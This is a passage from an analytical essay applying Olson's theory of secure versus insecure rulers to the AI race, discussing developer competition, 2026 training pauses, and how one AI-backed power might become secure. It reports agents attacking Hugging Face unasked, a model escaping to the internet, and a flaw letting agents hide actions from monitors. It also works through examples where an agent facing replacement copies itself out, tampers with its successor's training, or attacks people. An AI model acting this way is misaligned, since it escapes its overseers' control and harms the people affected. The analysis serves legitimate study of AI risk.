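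A balance of power doesn't always end this way. If each faction has its own region, its leader may prefer to become a small autocrat there, as the Chinese warlords did. Olson therefore adds that the factions must live mixed together or be unable to survive separately for some other reason. Even then, they may keep fighting, but they have a reason to stop if they can all gain from peace and trade, and if each can join with others to prevent any one faction from winning every election. Each faction then expects to be out of power some of the time and wants courts that will protect it when it is. This is the same motive as in Polishchuk and Syunyaev's model.

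The English settlement of 1689 suggests that people can plan far ahead without a secure winner like the one in the argument about AI. Rulers under the settlement do not need to be secure or patient, because they cannot easily break the rules everyone else relies on. Olson admits that elected leaders may have even shorter horizons than typical autocrats and that democracies lose a good deal of efficiency as a result. But people in secure democracies sign very long contracts and set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, because they expect the courts to outlast any government.

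Limits on rulers need not make a state weak. In *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2017) argue that the most capable states develop where rulers and civil society keep competing, rather than where the state dominates. With AI, getting such a result would depend on no developer, state or AI system becoming strong enough to overpower the rest.

### How well lasting democracies protect property

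Public borrowing offers a simple test, because lenders lose money if they trust the wrong ruler. Robinson contrasts Britain, which borrowed heavily at low rates after the revolution of 1688, with the France of Louis XIV, which tried to inflate away its debts. He sees no sign that the French kings thought their regime unstable, so a short horizon does not explain their conduct. Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), attribute England's improved borrowing to new limits on the Crown. Once the king needed Parliament's agreement to raise money and could not change the terms of a loan by himself, lenders had more reason to expect repayment, so a weaker king could borrow more. England was also fighting expensive wars and raising new taxes in these years, so it is hard to say how much the limits contributed.

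Olson also cites DeLong and Shleifer's *Princes and Merchants* (1992), which reports that European cities before the Industrial Revolution grew much faster under less autocratic governments. This evidence covers many more places than England, but city growth could be part of the reason some governments were less autocratic, since a growing city has more rich merchants who can resist a prince.

For modern countries, the best evidence comes from Clague and colleagues, who applied their six measures of safe property and contracts to democracies as well as autocracies. They expected a democracy's age to matter more than its leader's time in office. A leader who has just won a country's first election may face weak courts and be able to seize his opponents' assets to help him win again. Over time, courts build up precedents and people come to take elections for granted. Clague and colleagues noted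 in 1996 that American forecasters virtually never asked whether the next congressional elections would take place.

Older democracies scored better on all six measures, and the difference was statistically significant on three. As expected, an additional year of democracy was associated with a larger improvement than an additional year under the same elected leader. At the same level of income, the researchers estimated that an autocrat in his second year would score better than a two-year-old democracy on four of the six measures, but that after 25 years the democracy would be ahead on four. A democracy can also last much longer than any autocrat.

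These figures compare different countries, and many of the old democracies are in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. Those countries may protect property well for reasons that also helped their democracies survive.

When they compared each country only with itself at other times, they found that property became less safe as a democracy aged, the opposite of what they expected. They attribute this largely to Chile, Uruguay and Turkey. Each began the period as a fairly old democracy with poor property rights, came under autocrats who improved them, and then returned to democracy. The new democracy counted as young but inherited the improvements. Leaving out these three countries greatly weakened the unexpected result on two of the measures. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence that property is safer in older democracies still comes almost entirely from comparisons between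 countries.

Among countries that changed their form of government, property was on balance safer under the autocrats. Under them, inflation was significantly lower, a larger share of money was held in bank deposits, and ratings for contracts and nationalisation risk were better. Part of this may be due to timing, since autocrats tended to take over when a democracy was performing badly and often gave up power when the economy was doing well. The new democracies also had more inequality and political violence than the established ones. Still, people who replace a secure autocrat with an elected government may have to wait many years before their property is safer than it was under him, and many new democracies do not last that long.

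## Whether competition makes AI developers and AI agents short-sighted

An AI developer can lose its lead much faster than most kings lose their thrones. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A developer that expects a rival to overtake it within months has little reason to pay now for research that will make its models safer in three years, because it may no longer be in front when the benefit arrives.

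### Who can afford to be careful

Millidge made a related argument in 2023. Making an AI system pursue the goals people want it to pursue takes extra money and time, which people in the field call the alignment tax. Millidge thinks companies in an oligopoly can bear this tax but companies in a fully competitive market cannot.

Suppose an AI service costs 100 coins to provide and alignment adds 10. Three large companies that charge 130 can each pay for alignment and still earn 20 per sale. If hundreds of companies compete until the price falls to 100, a company that pays for alignment has to charge 110 to cover its costs, and its customers leave.

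Millidge expects this pressure to be even stronger among AI systems. They can copy themselves very easily and share code directly, so he compares them to bacteria, which multiply, swap genes and adapt to every available niche. A large population of competing AIs would have the variation and selection that evolution needs. The systems best at spreading would crowd out the rest, and whatever alignment developers had given them would disappear. He would therefore prefer a single aligned AI or, failing that, a few large models that power the whole economy, but he doubts that either will come about by default.

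His argument is about profit more than patience. A company with no profit cannot pay the alignment tax however much it cares about the future, while a rich company can pay it but may choose not to. Today's leading developers look more like the three large companies than the hundreds of small ones. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 in an $81 billion offering. Such companies have the money for safety, so if they neglect it, the reason could be fear of falling behind.

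How much developers have to fear from losing the lead depends on what second place is worth. A deposed king loses all his taxes, but a developer that falls three months behind still has customers, staff and data centres, so it may survive and even regain the lead within months. Losing the lead resembles losing a throne only if the winner takes everything. Alberto reports that President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". OpenAI takes the opposite position, at least in public, and Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes it as wanting many companies to succeed. Premise 1 is therefore much stronger if developers believe Trump's view, whether or not it is true.

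### When Anthropic promises to wait

Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it changed its policy, and in the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) its promises to delay depend on its competitors. These promises cover "highly capable" models, provisionally defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

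Anthropic promises to delay developing and releasing such a model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic promises to wait when it is ahead, and also when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety. In the second case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. But no promise to delay covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is when a developer would be most tempted to cut corners.

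This fits premise 2, that insecurity makes short-sighted conduct advantageous. However, Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. That stated reason still reflects concern for later years, and it is closer to the reasoning of the patient ruler who seizes a mill to pay his mutinous soldiers. He accepts a loss he would rather avoid because he wants to be in power later.

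The policy also describes a problem that more security would not solve. A catastrophe caused by AI would harm everyone, so a developer that hurries bears only part of the harm it risks, much as each of several warlords ignores what his tax costs the others. Even if every developer were certain to survive for fifty years, each would still have this reason to take too much risk. A single owner of the whole industry would take more of the harm into account, even if it were no more patient.

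Anthropic's old promise may have been weaker than it looked. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes one argument for dropping it, that Anthropic had a reason not to admit a model had become dangerous, because doing so would trigger very burdensome precautions or even a pause. *responsible scaling policy v3*, written by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. An autocrat who promises not to seize mills has the same difficulty, because nobody can make him keep the promise.

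Anthropic can also wait when it has not promised to. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the clause about a significant lead but adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This does not commit it to pausing, so its conduct in a close race is better evidence than the policy of whether competition makes it short-sighted.

### The pauses of 2026

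In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

Amodei (2026) responded to the attack in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that developers had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

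He proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and it was the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. The second included limits on the pace of progress and needs other companies, and probably governments, to agree. The third was co-operation with authoritarian states. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

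Later that month an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the July attack and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

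In November, Amodei disclosed in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic kept smaller research projects going. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). As an experiment, it also began waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

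### Why the developers held back

OpenAI's September pause is fairly weak evidence of far-sightedness. An agent that escapes can get its developer into trouble within days, so a manager who cared only about the next quarter might have stopped too. OpenAI did give something up by pausing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a "real competitive cost" and reports that the company did not know whether its rivals were following comparable standards. This is evidence against the idea that competitors can never stop unless everyone else does. But OpenAI spent 11 days repairing known flaws, and we can infer little from that about whether it would give up a year to reduce a danger that might never appear.

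Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no accident forced it. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern of one had caused it, and he called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the race was. Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to copy it. Protecting the weights benefits Anthropic as well as the public, since a stolen model could wipe out the company's lead. Still, a company with a very short horizon would be unlikely to slow down to protect a model it had not yet trained.

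Tech Trenches, a critical blog, doubts how much Anthropic gave up. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and only Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to begin. Anthropic had already listed a delay as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the essay appeared, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the essay may not have been the reason. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back another model, Mythos, from February to June and probably lost much of its lead of several months. If so, Anthropic accepted a less secure position in the race for the sake of caution, which premise 2 does not lead us to expect.

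Outside evaluators could in principle settle such doubts, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The Straits Times reports that two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards it used in production, but they had not verified the repairs.

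Fear of regulation may also have played a part, since a company that expects to face a law has reason to look responsible and to help write it. In his second essay, Amodei asked for a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Tech Trenches contrasts this with a weaker draft bill that, according to Politico, Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an immediate danger of a disaster, defined as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The blog adds that a company as rich as Anthropic can more easily afford testing and waiting than a newcomer can.

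OpenAI gives a more public-spirited reason for wanting common rules. Mint quotes it as arguing that shared standards are needed so that progress does not put more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". This amounts to agreeing with premise 2, since cautious developers would not need this protection if caution did not put them at a disadvantage when developers compete.

Even so, restraint that comes from fear of regulators or customers would be like the restraint of Grossman and Noh's ruler, who taxes lightly because he could lose power by taxing heavily. A developer that won control and no longer had to fear either group would lose this reason to be careful. Winning control would also remove a benefit of competition that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's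 responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices as a result. If he is right, caution can help a company hire this year, so even an insecure company has a reason to practise it. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field.

These explanations can all be true. The pauses show that competition doesn't make all restraint impossible, but it may still give developers more to lose by restraint, so that they choose less of it than they otherwise would. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the pauses lasted days or weeks, and no developer has taken an extra year on its own.

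### What it means for an AI agent to lose power

A ruler who loses power usually loses his income and may lose his life, so it is clear what he fears. An AI agent could lose its position in several ways, and whether it has reason to mind depends on its goals.

Shutdown is the most obvious way for an AI agent to lose its power. But many agents stop running when they finish a task, and an agent whose only goal is to finish the task loses nothing by stopping then. An earlier shutdown matters to it because the task would remain undone. A newer model may also replace an agent. Developers now release new models every few months, so a model whose goal was to remain its developer's best would have a high hazard rate. An agent may also keep running but lose computing power, money or permissions to a rival, like a warlord who still rules somewhere but cannot count on keeping any particular valley.

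An agent with lasting goals can plan beyond its own end if something else will keep pursuing those goals with enough resources. A successor with the same goals would do this, much as a loyal son carries on a king's plans. If developers train the successor to have different goals, the agent's goals lose power, even if the new model has the same name.

Amodei describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as sacrificing themselves for the success of their group. If that is accurate, each agent treated its own end as a small loss, and we could better judge how far ahead it looked from the group's prospects than from its own. But the agents may only have learned in training that such behaviour gets tasks done, so the incident is poor evidence that they valued the distant future.

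Premise 2 applies to an agent that does have lasting goals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such an agent expects to achieve 40 units of its goal by working as instructed for years. It could instead try to copy itself to computers its developer does not control, with a one-in-five chance of achieving 100 units and otherwise nothing. The attempt would achieve 20 units on average, so the agent keeps working. Then it learns that a model with different goals will replace it next week. Working until then would achieve only one unit, so it tries to escape, even though its patience has not changed. An agent that cared about nothing after next week would have had less reason to try.

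An AI agent might also try to influence its successor. Anthropic's February policy lists the danger that AI systems used inside AI companies could manipulate how those companies train the next systems, or tamper with the evidence about their safety. An agent that succeeded would have secured its own heir, so it would be less desperate and could plan further ahead, but its developer would not be better off.

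We can learn only a little about this from experiments on time preference in language models. Goli and Singh (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, offered two of OpenAI's older models hypothetical choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, and found them less patient than people. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that the choices of a later model, GPT-4o, fitted a curve often used for people, in which the value of a reward drops steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. But the models were never going to receive the money, and they may have been imitating human answers, since they had learned from text in which people discuss such choices. Goli and Singh also found that the models were more patient in some languages than in others, which is evidence against a settled preference.

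These experiments measured time preference and left out the hazard rate. To test premise 2, researchers could give an agent a long task in which it can invest resources for later use, and vary the stated chance that another model will replace it at each step. The replacement would continue the task in one version and abandon it in the other. If a higher chance of replacement made the agent invest less only in the second version, the agent would be behaving like Olson's insecure ruler. To test premise 5, researchers would also need to remove the risk of replacement completely and see whether the agent then planned far ahead. Even a clear result might not carry over to a more capable agent that believed the risk was real.

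### Why competition might reward patience

Competition may reward impatience and still leave most of the wealth with the patient. Suppose two AI systems each own machines worth 100 coins that earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests all its earnings, and the other reinvests half and spends the rest. After 50 years the first owns machines worth about 11,700 coins and the second about 1,150. The patient owner now holds 91 per cent of the machines, although neither owner has become more patient.

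*Evolution and Market Behavior* (Blume and Easley, 1992) gives a more general version for investors who bet on uncertain outcomes. Among investors who judge the odds equally well, those who save the largest share of their wealth eventually hold almost all of it. A big saver who judges the odds badly can still lose out. The economist Robin Hanson draws the broader conclusion that competition in the long run favours whoever takes the longest view. If he is right, a competitive world would become far-sighted even if no one won the competition.

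The argument depends on owners being able to keep what they save. A danger that both owners share need not reverse the result. If raiders took 8 per cent of both owners' machines every year, the first, more patient owner would still pull ahead, because it would lose the same share and reinvest more. Suppose instead that the second owner spends the other half of its earnings on guards and loses nothing, while the first still loses 8 per cent. After 50 years the first owns about 180 coins' worth of machines and the second about 1,150. The first falls behind if raiders take more than about 4.5 per cent a year, and above that rate competition favours the owner who pays for guards over the one who spends more on machines.

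Millidge doubts that savings would be safe. He thinks people who own a little capital when AI takes over the economy might live on its growth for a long time, but they would depend on much smarter beings to respect their property rights. He considers it extremely unlikely that these beings, in fierce competition with each other, would do so forever.

Selection also takes time. After three years, the patient owner in the first example has 133 coins' worth of machines and the other has 116, a gap too small to decide much. If one developer could win the AI race within a few years, the race might end before patient developers had gained much of an advantage.

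A developer can profit from some long-term investments, such as data centres that last for years and model weights that are well protected from rivals. Competitors may therefore spend enormous sums on the future. It is harder for them to profit from a delay that makes everyone safer, because the developer that waits loses part of its lead while its rivals benefit from the added safety without having waited. So even a market full of patient developers could take on too little of the alignment tax.

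## Whether one AI-backed power could become secure

Someone could win the AI race and still not be secure. A general who has beaten every foreign army may still be in danger from his own guards, and the ruler of a small mountain country may be secure without having beaten anyone. Premise 3 (competition ends with one agent or coalition in control) and premise 4 (the winner is secure) therefore need separate support.

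The word "singleton" can make the two premises look like one. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, so it is secure by definition. A company far ahead of its rivals is not a singleton if its engineers could still take control of its AI or a foreign state could bomb its data centres.

A singleton, as Bostrom uses the word, could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. He thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually, partly because people have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. But that took thousands of years, and many empires broke up along the way, so the trend is weak evidence about how the present AI race will end.

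### How a lead in AI could keep growing

A lead in AI may shrink because rivals copy it, or grow because the leader uses it to get further ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies to find when each happens. The model tracks how much better the leader's AI is, how much more widely the leader uses it, and how much more hardware the leader has for running it. Together with investment, these gaps determine how much richer the leader is.

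The gaps can widen each other. Better AI is worth using in more places, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Wider use also brings in income to pay for more chips and data centres, which allow still wider use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap in quality and the gap in use both start at 10 units. Each year, each gap loses 20 per cent of its own size as the follower catches up, and gains 30 per cent of the other gap's size. In the first year both lose 2 units and gain 3, so they grow to 11 units, and after two years they reach 12.1. If each gained only 10 per cent of the other, both would lose 2 units and gain 1 in the first year, and would gradually disappear. In general, the lead grows if the product of the two rates of gain (here 0.3 × 0.3) exceeds the product of the two rates of loss (0.2 × 0.2).

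Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. It can work even if AI never speeds up AI research. If AI does speed it up, and rivals cannot copy the results fast enough, the quality gap grows by itself and the leader pulls away, regardless of the rest of the model.

A shortage of chips slows the leader at first, because the leader cannot run more AI than its hardware allows. Later the shortage may protect its lead, since a richer economy can build more data centres than a poorer one. Slow investment delays the leader in getting too far ahead for rivals to catch up, but cannot prevent this if chips are plentiful.

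Sytsma calls this outcome a "decisive economic advantage", a self-reinforcing lead that grows until no policy the follower could realistically adopt would restore the balance. He ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the strength of each effect at random from a wide range. The two economies moved back towards balance in about 21 per cent of the runs. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the lead also reinforced itself, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

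These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, and he does not offer them as forecasts. In roughly five runs out of eight, AI progress compounds faster than rivals can copy it, and in this model that alone guarantees a growing lead. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the other 1,500 or so runs, only 82 ended with a gap that large, and more than half moved back towards balance.

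For the top of his range for self-reinforcing progress, he assumed that only the leader automates AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up never reaches the follower. These assumptions may be wrong if the follower automates its own research a few months later. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are about that far apart.

The model may also make leads last longer than they would in practice. In the model, the follower catches up at the same proportional rate however far behind it falls, though a country that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a growing lead would level off at a very large size. He also leaves out alliances and political responses, and assumes that AI can do all human work and that nobody loses control of it.

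A country 100 times as rich as its rival would not necessarily rule it. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance, and a poor country with nuclear missiles might keep its independence for a long time. His model therefore gives more support to the claim that one power could get far ahead than to premise 3.

The essay *how to make the future better* describes how a country or company with a temporary lead in technology might permanently outgrow everyone else without a war. It could use its lead to claim the resources of the solar system, which nobody yet owns. Whoever claimed them first could gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun.

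### Rivals who can sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects sabotage, perhaps none will try to win outright, and the rivalry could go on indefinitely.

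This depends on rivals noticing the attempt in time, knowing what to hit and being willing to risk a war. A leading power could hide its best work, spread it over many sites or bury its data centres.

Sytsma's simulations suggest that rivals who rely on economic measures could easily act too late. He took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower act once the leader was five times as rich. The table gives the share of these runs in which the strongest version of each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

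| Follower's policy | AI progress feeds on itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and research | 12% | 93% |
| Keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets | 1% | 19% |

The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs. When progress is self-reinforcing, a follower that starts restricting chips and research early enough succeeds in about a quarter of the runs. A state that fears this kind of race therefore has reason to act while still unsure whether the leader is pulling away.

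A stalemate might also arise if defence became much easier than attack. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, mentions this as a way for a balance of power to last for ever. Either stalemate would make premise 3 false, but the two would affect rulers' horizons differently. States that can wreck each other's data centres at any time remain insecure, whereas states that nobody can successfully attack may be as safe from outsiders as a ruler who has conquered the world.

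### Removing the dangers that rulers face

Olson's rulers can lose power to foreign armies, to their own officers, or by dying. Suppose a ruler's yearly chance of losing power is 2 per cent from foreign rivals, 6 per cent from his own officers and 4 per cent from natural death. The table compares what the tax from the mill in the earlier example is worth to him with the 100 coins he would gain by seizing the mill.

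| Dangers that remain | Yearly chance of losing power | Value of the mill's tax |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals, officers and death | 12% | 33 |
| Officers and death | 10% | 38 |
| Rivals only | 2% | 100 |
| None | 0% | 167 |

Defeating every foreign rival hardly changes the ruler's calculation, and he still gains by seizing the mill. Loyal guards and an endless life would bring him to the point of sparing it even if he had defeated nobody. With these numbers, his decision depends mostly on premise 4, although the argument about AI seems to rely mostly on premise 3. If invasion were his main danger, defeating foreign rivals would matter more than loyal guards and an endless life.

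AI might remove death as a danger to a ruler's power. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer or training an AI to imitate him very closely. Stalin could then live indefinitely, so there would be no succession crisis, and he could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last forever if outsiders left it alone.

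The copies might still quarrel. If Stalin wanted communism to triumph, every copy could want the same thing. But if he wanted to be in charge himself, each copy might want to be in charge too, and he would have filled his government with rivals as dangerous as he was. To avoid this, the copies would have to be driven more by loyalty to a cause, or to the original Stalin, than by his ambition.

Even a ruler who does not want to live forever could fix the aims of his government. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever people can, could preserve a set of goals indefinitely. Forethought's summary of the argument imagines a dominant power that writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. The AGI controls the army and police, or the robots that do their work. The ruler keeps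 copies of it in several places so that no accident can destroy it. As the AI systems in use learn and change, officials can reload the original and ask it whether they still follow the constitution. This would be like the American Supreme Court being able to consult James Madison.

This argument is more careful than some earlier ones about societies that never change. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, the writer Holden Karnofsky described his own main treatment of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy". Even so, checking new systems against the original may become difficult. If the newer systems are much more capable, the original may not understand what they are planning, and it could mistakenly reassure an official who asks about them.

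As MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out, a ruler with AI soldiers and officials would also no longer depend on human supporters, who could overthrow him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a head of state or general could use such systems to seize power.

### Finding out who is loyal

A ruler's tenure is secure only if he believes he is safe, and Olson's rulers can never be sure what their officers think. Bostrom expects reliable lie detection and better surveillance to help a singleton form. He thinks that these, combined with mind control and other security technologies, might make it permanently stable. Developers who understood an AI well enough could examine its workings instead of asking it questions. MacAskill adds that a ruler who could design his subjects, whether AI systems or future children, could make them want to obey, so he would not need to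 spy on them.

But whoever builds the army may make it loyal to someone other than the ruler. Davidson and colleagues warn that the leaders of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty to themselves. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once deployed. A ruler who does not understand the technology would then fear his engineers instead of his generals. He could ask other engineers, or another AI, to check their work, but he would have to trust the checkers.

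An AI army could also mutiny more easily than a human one. Clague and colleagues argued that a human officer obeys partly because he expects the others to obey, and that a plotter takes a great risk in asking them whether they will. Copies of the same AI model would predict each other much more easily. OpenAI's agents have already acted together without orders when they attacked Hugging Face.

Suppose each of 1,000 human guards has a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. About ten will be disloyal, too few to overpower the rest. If the guards are instead copies of one AI model with a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, all 1,000 may turn on the ruler at once.

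If the ruler adopts a new version of the model every year, and each version carries this 1 per cent risk, he will probably last for decades. He would spare the mill, since its tax would be worth 125 coins to him. But his chance of lasting 100 years is only about 37 per cent, and of lasting 500 years below 1 per cent. An immortal ruler may therefore be secure enough to look after orchards but still have little reason to care about the distant future.

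He could avoid the yearly risk by keeping a version that has already proved loyal. This is safe only if no rival is improving its own AI, because otherwise his guards will soon be out of date. Defeating all his rivals would therefore help protect him from his own guards. This is one of the better reasons to expect premise 4 to follow from premise 3.

### Partners, copies and outsiders

If a coalition wins, its members may still have reason to fear each other. Suppose three companies together control all advanced AI, and each charges its own fee to every business that uses it. The companies may charge too much even if they are safe from outsiders, like several warlords taxing the same village.

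They could solve this by putting all the fees into one account and taking a third each. No company would then gain by raising its own fee beyond what was best for all of them. But this works only if the strongest company cannot empty the account, so the coalition needs some way to enforce the shares.

Partners sometimes stay together because they fear each other. Suppose that any two of the three companies could overpower the third, but in a fight between two the stronger would win. The two strongest could expel the weakest and divide its share. But the stronger of those two could then defeat the other, so the weaker one will refuse if it thinks ahead. The coalition lasts because no member is safe without it, much as the English factions of 1689 accepted Parliament because none could dominate the rest. The coalition would collapse if one company made a discovery that let it defeat the other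 two together.

A single AI system faces a similar problem if it works through many copies, because copies that start with the same goals may learn different things and come to disagree. The system may also need to build more capable successors and make sure they share its goals, a problem that human developers have not solved for AI. If it expects to fail at this, it has the same reason to favor the short term as a king without an heir.

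Outsiders may reappear too. Someone could steal a copy of the winner's AI or invent a new weapon in secret. Bostrom notes that even a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth. Such surprises would become rarer as the world approached what MacAskill calls "technological maturity", when nothing is left to invent. Until then, a winner could try to protect itself by controlling all research, but it would be safe only as long as it kept everyone else backward. It might therefore neglect even basic development, as Mobutu did with his country's roads.

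### The last stage of the contest

The contest may become more dangerous as it nears its end, even if competition makes rulers short-sighted only until the winner has removed the remaining dangers one by one.

A rival state might value its independence at 100 coins and expect to lose 40 in retaliation if it sabotages the leader. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that the leader will take over, waiting is worth 80 coins and sabotage 60, so it waits. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, waiting is worth only 50, so it sabotages the leader. In that case, the leader is in most danger just before it wins. If it knows this, it has reason to hide its progress and hurry through the last stage.

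The leader may take great risks with everyone's safety at this point. Suppose a developer has built an AI that will give it lasting power if it works as intended, but that has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and killing everyone. Another year of testing would cut that chance to 1 per cent, but there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival would finish first during that year.

If the developer cares only about gaining control, it goes ahead now, because its chance of success is 90 per cent now and about 69 per cent after the tests (0.7 × 0.99). Greater patience would not make it wait, because waiting risks losing control of the whole future. If it had no rival, it would wait and have a 99 per cent chance of success.

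This developer wins nine times out of ten and can be careful from then on, but in the tenth case nobody is left to benefit from its care. When Feng drove out the bandits, the surviving farmers could plant again and rebuild their herds. Some of the harms people fear from an AI race would leave no survivors, so no amount of good government afterwards could make up for them.

The transition could also last a long time. In Sytsma's runs where AI progress sped up further AI progress, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as the follower, and in the others it took longer. The contest for political control might continue after that.

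A leader with a wide and obvious lead may be more careful. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay dangerous models when it is well ahead. But a wide lead may also frighten rivals into attacking. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force would be costly and risky when opponents have significant power, and that trying to prevent one can be too.

The contest may also have a lasting effect on what kind of person rules. According to MacAskill, the values of the people who first gain power during the transition to AGI could shape civilisation for as long as it lasts, because those people may never die or may control what their successors want. If careless or ruthless competitors are more likely to win, security would let them stay that way after the danger that made those traits useful had passed.

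### Long horizons without a winner

Competitors could also become more secure by making agreements that none of them can break. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty between them. Each would need to inspect the other's systems closely enough to confirm that they would obey it. If this worked, neither country would have to trust the other's leaders, and both could plan far ahead without either winning.

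This would let governments make credible commitments to each other even though they have no judge above them. It would require understanding how AI systems work much better than anyone does now. A country could also cheat by building a secret army outside the treaty, so inspectors would have to search for hidden systems as well as examine declared ones.

Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a different agreement, between people and AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. They argue that, under present law, the two sides would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do best by attacking, whatever the other did, although both would be better off at peace. People can switch off such a system or take what it has gained, so it has little reason to rely on peaceful co-operation. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems own property, make contracts and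 sue people who wrong them, as companies can. The two sides could then trade, and over time each might gain more from trade than from attacking.

Legal protection can lengthen an AI system's horizon without giving it power over others. Suppose a system could gain 40 coins by attacking people, or earn 5 coins a year by working for them, and it discounts future income at 5 per cent a year. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that people will confiscate its earnings and shut it down, the work is worth only 5/0.25, or 20 coins, so the system attacks. If the law protects it completely, the work is worth 5/0.05, or 100 coins, so it keeps working.

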